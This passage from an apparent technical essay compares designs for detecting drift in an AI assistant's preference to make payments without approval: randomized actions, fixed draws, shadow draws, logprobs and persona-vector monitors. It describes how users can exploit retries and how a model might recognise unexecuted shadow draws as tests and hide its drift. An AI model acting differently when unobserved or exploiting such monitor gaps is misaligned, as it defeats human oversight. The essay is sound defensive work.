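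The same formula applies to the risk that builds up over the steps of a long task, but here a person who wants the assistant to skip approval can pick one valuable request, repeat it, and stop after the first success, so the operator no longer controls how many draws the assistant makes on that request. The next table gives the chance of at least one solo action at the starting gap of -2.

| Temperature | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
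|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 72% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 17% | 60% | 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 15% |

A low temperature helps, but not if attempts are free and unlimited. Estimates of harm per bad draw are also too low in this situation, because they are based on ordinary requests rather than the ones somebody has chosen to repeat.

### Fixed draws, retry limits and exclusions

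One remedy is to give each request a fixed draw. Cotter and colleagues do this with a hash function, which turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. If the assistant's software calculates u this way, using a secret key, 50 identical tries together have the same 2% chance of success as one. Identical customers also get identical treatment if the hash covers only the request and not the customer's name.

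This protects only against exact repeats, since even a trivial difference in wording produces a new number. The operator can reduce the problem by grouping similar requests and giving each group one number. Wu and colleagues compare these approaches with a simpler one, where all cases share one number. They prove that a shared number perfectly preserves the fairness of the original odds, while separate numbers can lead to almost as much inconsistency between similar cases as coin tosses would. But a shared number makes the totals far less predictable. The table shows the idea applied to 200 different requests, with p at 11.9%.

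| How the software assigns draws | Expected solo actions | Standard deviation | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each request | 24 | 4.6 | 200 |
| One for each group of ten similar requests | 24 | 14.5 | 20 |
| One for all requests | 24 | 65 | 1 |

If requests are grouped in tens, overseers need about ten times as many to measure the rate equally well. If all requests share a single number, the rate no longer tracks p. For example, if the software kept the number 0.3 permanently, the assistant would switch suddenly, as under the best-option policy, but earlier. It would ask every time until p reached 30% on day 58, then act alone in all 200 decisions a day.

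Giving each request its own fixed draw preserves the readout and can even improve it. If overseers give the assistant the same 200 saved requests each month, each request has the same u every time. When p rises from 11.9% to 15%, about six requests switch from asking to acting alone, and none switch back unless the model's values fluctuate. With fresh draws, a rise of six between two rounds could easily happen by chance. But running the saved requests more often adds no information, because the 200 draws never change.

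Fixed draws also repeat unlucky results. If a request happens to get a low number, the assistant acts alone every time anyone sends it, until p falls below that number or the operator blocks the request. The operator therefore needs a way to correct how the assistant handles individual requests after a complaint.

If each try has a 2% chance of producing a solo action, limiting a person to five tries keeps their chance of getting at least one below 10%. The limit has to cover reworded versions of the same request. Because it applies per person, if 1,000 people each used all five tries, about 96 of them would still get a solo action.

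Retries can distort the readout even when a limit keeps them harmless. Suppose half of the requests have a 10% chance of a solo action and half have a 2% chance. The share of first tries that end in a solo action is 6%. If people repeated every request until it succeeded, the 10% requests would take 10 tries on average and the 2% requests would take 50, so the share over all tries would be 2 in 60, or 3.3%. Overseers might conclude that the assistant had become more cautious when only its users' behavior had changed. They can avoid this error by counting only first tries.

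If one success would be seriously harmful, the safest remedy is for the assistant to always take its preferred option instead of sampling, as with irreversible actions and refusals. While the assistant still prefers asking, repeated attempts can then succeed only through the small instability that Larsen found at temperature zero. As before, overseers can no longer track the assistant's preference through how often it picks each option, and a fixed requirement for human approval is still necessary in case that preference reverses.

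### Contests in which a predictable policy loses

Predictability can be a weakness. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choices are predictable loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern.

Inspections have the same structure. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover and faces someone who can count the visits and choose when to break the rules. In a game with two periods, one visit and one possible violation, the inspector loses 1 if a violation goes undetected and gains 1 if it is detected. If the inspector always visits in the first period, the other party waits and breaks the rules in the second. If the inspector always visits in the second, the other party breaks them in the first. Either way the inspector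 loses 1. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of one third and otherwise in the second, which reduces the average loss to one third.

The inspector can announce these odds as long as the individual draws stay secret. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who commits to them openly can deter violations for as long as visits remain, and benefits from this when a detected violation harms both sides. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how Los Angeles airport applied the same idea. Its police could not cover every road and terminal, and an attacker could learn a fixed schedule by watching. From August 2007 they used software that chose checkpoints at random. The odds depended on the damage an attack could do and were set on the assumption that attackers might know them. The software also warned the police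 if their manual changes made the schedule too predictable.

These examples support randomness, but not odds that follow the system's own preferences. The best odds in a contest leave the opponent nothing to exploit. Suppose a matching-pennies player receives 4 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails, while the opponent receives 1 for any mismatch. The player should still choose heads exactly half of the time, because the opponent could exploit any other rate. The higher payoff for heads changes only the opponent's best odds, from 50% heads to 20%. Overseers could not tell from the player's frequencies how much it valued heads.

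In a contest, a softmax player's choices would reveal its preference, so an opponent could exploit the same pattern that overseers use to detect drift. Against an opponent who had been choosing heads and tails equally often, heads would be worth 2 on average and tails 0.5, so at T = 1 the player would choose heads 82% of the time. If the opponent noticed and switched to tails, it would win 82% of rounds instead of half, at least until the player adjusted.

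Current language models are poor at such games without help. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that models without a randomization tool nearly always made the same choice in a given game, and that this choice depended on their own prize and the order of the options. Some models given a tool stopped using it as their own prize rose. After seeing relatively few choices, an opponent could earn more than it could against a properly mixed strategy, and what it learned might work against other copies of the same model. *Failure to Mix* (2025) likewise found that models could work out the right odds by reasoning but did not follow them. The designer should therefore have separate software make the draws in contests too, and should require the model to use it.

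An AI system is in a contest of this kind if someone with opposing interests can gain by predicting its next action and would lose by guessing wrong. A system that chooses which expense claims to examine meets both conditions, as does a monitor that can send only some of another AI system's actions to a human reviewer. The assistant that decides whether to ask for approval usually doesn't, because knowing that it will ask doesn't help anyone get around the person who approves the payment.

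If a failed try carries no penalty, even a 2% chance is worth pursuing, and randomness helps the person who keeps trying. If a failed try brings a penalty and ends the game, as in von Stengel's model, a 2% chance is worth taking only when the gain is more than 49 times the penalty.

Sharp thresholds create a milder version of the same problem, because people may adjust their cases to fall on the favourable side. Wu and colleagues note that gradually changing odds offer some protection. If an adjustment moves the gap from -0.05 to 0.05, a best-option assistant switches from always asking to always acting alone, while a softmax assistant at T = 1 becomes only 2.5 percentage points more likely to act alone. However, the softmax assistant was already acting alone 49% of the time before the adjustment.

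An assistant may have to do both kinds of work, such as paying invoices and choosing which ones to inspect. The operator can then set the odds of inspection according to how much a dishonest supplier could gain, and let only the assistant's other decisions follow its preferences. Overseers should exclude inspections when they measure drift, because the inspection rate would change with suppliers' incentives even if the assistant's values stayed the same.

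## Acting on the best option while recording how close the choice was

Under a randomized policy, overseers measure the assistant's preference from its real actions. In the strongest alternative, the assistant always takes its best option and overseers measure the preference gap some other way. In the running example, the assistant would ask in all 200 of its daily decisions until day 100, while a separate record showed d rising from -2.

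If a model supplies values and ordinary software turns them into actions, overseers can record how close the choice was by logging d. Drawing the action at random would only add noise to a number they already have. But most language models produce a choice rather than a value, and a value that a model states when asked may not be the one that governs its actions. For these models, overseers have to look at the probability the model gave each option, at extra choices that nobody carries out, or at activity inside the model.

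### Recording the probability of each option

Overseers who can read token probabilities can have the model answer "ask" or "act" in a separate field, log the probability of each answer, and have the assistant take the more likely option. At T = 1, the logged probability of acting alone would be 11.9% on day 0 and 49.5% on day 99, although the assistant would ask every time.

The method adds almost no computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway, and it removes the sampling noise. If the log-odds vary from job to job with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average over a day's 200 decisions has a standard error of 0.035, so overseers could reliably detect a rise of 0.1 above a well-measured baseline. The assistant drifts that far in five days, while counting its choices gave an alarm around day 18.

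A model's owner always has access to the probabilities, but customers can see them only if the provider shares them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's API reports that some GPT-5 models returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," although GPT-5.1 did return some probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for a setting can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A customer who built a monitor on these probabilities could lose it by switching models.

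The probabilities can also fail to show how close the choice was. Training without an entropy term pushes them towards 0 or 1 even when the options are close in value, and reordering the options can change them.

### Why the whole reasoning has to run again

Most of a reasoning model's uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it will follow. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, distinguish the odds of an answer given one finished piece of reasoning from the odds over all the ways the reasoning could go. Overseers need the second quantity, which is a sum over every possible line of reasoning c:

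P(act alone) = sum of P(c) × P(act alone given c)

Suppose 11.9% of the assistant's lines of reasoning end in favour of acting alone. The chance that it answers "act" might be 0.1% once it has written "so I should check with someone first", and 99.9% once it has concluded the opposite. The log would then contain 0.001 for most decisions and 0.999 for the rest. The average over many decisions would still be about 12%, but each entry would give no more information about the gap than a single yes-or-no choice. Averaging the log-odds instead would give -5.3, far from the true value of -2.

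*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. Across four data sets, reasoning usually made answers more accurate but made the answer's probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average, so length was not the cause. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers remained reliable.

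Those tests concerned correctness rather than preference, but the mechanism should apply to both, because it only requires that the answer follow from text the model has already written. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports that, in tests that included yes-or-no questions, reasoning also concentrated the output probabilities of text models. The average difference can be modest. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a confidence measure based on token probabilities was 3–20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it.

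To see how close a choice was, overseers have to sample the whole reasoning again from the beginning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate the odds of each answer at any point by stopping the reasoning there and sampling new continuations. In one illustration, the leading answer to a problem changed from 12 to 18 partway through. Continuations sampled after that change would mostly have given 18, so they would have revealed little about how open the question was at the start.

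The idea of a best-option policy is complicated for a reasoning assistant, because acting on its first conclusion is already a random draw. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B decide 100 times whether to interview the same job candidate. On eight prompts that they selected because the answers varied, its answer was yes 46.3% of the time on average, so whether a candidate got an interview depended heavily on the run.

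A builder can make the assistant choose the best option more often by sampling several lines of reasoning and following the majority. With ten samples and ties going to asking, the assistant would act alone about once in 13 days at the starting gap, instead of 24 times a day. But the vote can't make a close choice certain. By day 75, when each sample has a 37.8% chance of coming out for acting alone, the assistant would still act alone about 26 times a day under the majority rule.

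### Shadow draws

A shadow draw is a sampled choice that the software records but doesn't carry out. Suppose the assistant always acts on its best option, and the software also takes one shadow draw per decision at T = 1. The 200 shadow draws a day have the same odds as the softmax assistant's real choices, so the alarm comes on the same day, around day 18. By then the softmax assistant has acted on about 500 bad draws, and this one hasn't acted on any.

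Overseers can then choose the temperature solely for how much information the draws give. At a gap of -2, the most informative temperature gives only about 5% more information per draw than T = 1. Taking more draws per decision helps more. Ten would bring the alarm forward to about day 9, as pooling ten copies did.

The method requires only that the model can be queried in the same state, including its memory and instructions, as when it makes its real choices. The compute needed depends on whether the model reasons. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable extra query that Anthropic uses to find misuse. After each response, the software adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of the conversation's safety. This takes little compute because the system has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate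 results, so it has to handle only the instruction and a few words of output.

A shadow draw can reuse the stored conversation in the same way, but it has to branch off before the real response. If the decision to ask were already in the context, the model would probably repeat it. If the model reasons before deciding, each draw also needs new reasoning. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per decision, one shadow draw raises the total to 2,000 tokens, and ten raise it to 11,000.

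All this assumes that the model chooses the same way whether or not its choice will be carried out. It might not if it can tell that nobody will carry out the choice, and its written output may not reveal that it has noticed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where it took a conversation for a test without saying so.

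A constant difference between shadow and real choices would still leave a visible trend, but a growing difference could hide it. On day 42, for example, the true chance of acting alone is 23.8%, twice the baseline. If by then the assistant recognised half of its shadow draws and always asked in those, the recorded share would be 11.9%, the same as the baseline.

The majority vote offers some protection, because every sample counts towards a real action and all ten prompts can be identical. However, a model that knew about the vote could still infer that one dissenting sample would not change the outcome. Shadow draws also stop at the decision, so they don't show what the assistant would do next. For example, an assistant that actually began a payment without asking might see a warning on the next screen and then ask.

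### Reading activations along a trait direction

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors as a way to measure character traits in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A persona vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one trait, and software can derive it from a plain description of the trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use these vectors to monitor a model's traits and to change them without retraining.

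*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. The monitor uses seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction).

For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired each with 30 questions. The trait's direction d_t is the average activation under the encouraging instructions minus the average under the discouraging ones, scaled to length 1. At each checkpoint k, they averaged the activations over 115 neutral prompts to get h(k), and measured how far the model had moved along each direction:

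shift(k) = h(k)·d_t - h(0)·d_t

A statistical model then used the seven shifts to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and the monitor flagged the checkpoint if the prediction was above 6%. On 468 checkpoints from three kinds of training data that it had not seen, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones (about four) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five).

Each reading takes little compute, because the model processes the prompts without writing anything. Most of the compute goes into calibration, which took 12 training runs for each model, with behavioural tests at 13 checkpoints in each run. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Kaplan notes that outside evaluators of closed models and API customers don't have this access.

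The directions seem durable. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early in OLMo-3-7B's training could still steer the finished assistant's behaviour. This supports reusing a fixed set of directions after retraining, although a direction that steers a model well may not measure it accurately.

The readings track behaviour less reliably. Two LLaMA runs moved about equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Only the full set of seven shifts distinguished them. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the distance reached its full size within ten training steps and no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. They expect that changing the model, training method or starting point may require recalibration.

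An activation reading also doesn't measure d. Power-seeking is only loosely related to whether the assistant prefers acting alone to asking. Overseers would need a direction for that preference, and would have to compare its readings with choice frequencies to learn how large a shift matters. An early warning isn't certain either. The monitor flagged 20 of 24 dangerous runs at or before the point where misaligned answers passed the threshold, but Kaplan describes the two signals as arriving at about the same time. The advantage is clearest in cases like Kaplan's, where the readings moved while a reasoning model's answers did not.

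Developers have more reason to use internal monitors now that some newer models reveal less of their thinking in words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The post, published on 3 December, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is moving towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Anthropic's production monitoring uses tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

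Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one such tool from two copies of a language model. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so investigators have to check the descriptions by other methods.

### What only real conduct can show

Randomized action remains useful to people who can't see inside the system or query it. A company whose assistant pays suppliers can count unapproved payments in its own accounts. At T = 0.25, it would see about nine by day 30 and could tell that this was too many if it knew the stated odds. Under a best-option policy with shadow draws, the company would see none until day 100. The operator could share the shadow record, but the company would have to trust that the record was complete and that the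 model would have acted as recorded.

Acting on some draws also tests whether shadow choices match real ones. The operator could carry out ten of the 200 shadow draws each day and compare the real and shadow rates. At T = 1, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points would take about 1,900 real draws, or 190 days, and about 230 of those draws would be bad. Using T = 0.25 for all the real choices in one reversible kind of decision would do less harm, because bad draws are rare at that setting, but the check would be less precise.

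### Asking a person when the choice is close

Another design lets the system take its best option when the gap is wide and has it ask a person to decide when the gap is narrow. People can then watch for drift by tracking how often it asks. This can't work in the running example as it stands, because asking is already one of the two options and the assistant always takes it at first.

Suppose instead that the assistant decides whether to pay an invoice at once or hold it for review. Let d be the value of paying minus the value of holding, again starting at -2 and rising by 0.02 a day. The assistant asks a person whenever d is between -0.5 and 0.5. It asks no questions until day 75, then asks about all 200 invoices a day until around day 125, when it starts paying them without asking. The number of questions jumps as suddenly as the number of payments would under a plain best-option policy,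 but overseers have 50 days to respond before any invoice is paid without their input.

If the gaps start out spread evenly between -3 and -1, the signal is gradual.

| Day | Range of gaps | Invoices referred to a person, out of 200 | Invoices paid without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3.0 to -1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | -2.5 to -0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | -2.0 to 0.0 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | -1.5 to 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
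| 100 | -1.0 to 1.0 | 100 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.0 to 2.0 | 50 | 150 |
| 175 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 | 200 |

The assistant starts asking questions soon after day 25, well before a best option first changes on day 50. It asks less often once the drift has passed through the range, and by day 175 it has stopped asking. A low rate of asking can mean that the assistant firmly holds either its original preferences or the opposite ones. Overseers should therefore record which option the assistant leaned towards in each question, and how often the person chose the other.

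The system also needs a way to tell which choices are close, and any weakness in that measure becomes a weakness in the system. Welch and colleagues warn that a model that uses its answer's probability to decide whether to abstain may abstain too rarely after reasoning, because it appears confident in wrong answers. Measuring agreement among samples is safer. Suppose all the invoices have the same gap, and the assistant samples its decision ten times at T = 1 and asks a person unless at least seven samples agree. It would ask about 5 invoices a day at the start, 18 on day 25 and 53 on day 50, so the drift would show up gradually even though every invoice has the same gap. At the starting gap, it would wrongly pay about two invoices a year.

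Fewer samples may be enough. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) combined the agreement between a model's answers with its stated confidence. With only two samples, the combination separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone did with many more. They tested questions with known answers, so a builder would have to check whether it also works for preferences.

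How often an assistant asks questions can change for reasons other than drift in the preference being tracked. Cursor's agent began asking more questions to avoid a penalty, and Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks. Questions also use up people's attention. If reviewers start approving whatever the assistant suggests, the number of questions is still a signal of drift, but the review no longer prevents harm.

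### Matching the design to the decision

How often a decision comes up matters as much as how serious it is. If a decision comes up once a month, 2,000 real draws would take 167 years, but overseers could take 2,000 shadow draws on saved cases in a day. The table lists a suitable design for each kind of case.

| Case | How the system should act | How to watch for drift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
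| Frequent and reversible | Best option, with real draws at a low temperature in one kind of decision | Shadow draws, compared with the real choices | Some bad draws every year |
| Rare | Best option, asking a person when the choice is close | Many shadow draws on saved cases | The model may recognise saved cases as tests |
| Irreversible | Only with a person's approval, whatever the system prefers | Shadow draws, plus activation readings where possible | No real choices to compare them with |
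| No internal access, but queries allowed | Best option | Full answers, sampled repeatedly on a fixed panel | The cost of new reasoning for every sample |
| No access except to the system's actions | Real draws at stated odds, for reversible decisions only | The count of real actions, or the rate of asking | Bad draws, and a slower warning at low temperatures |
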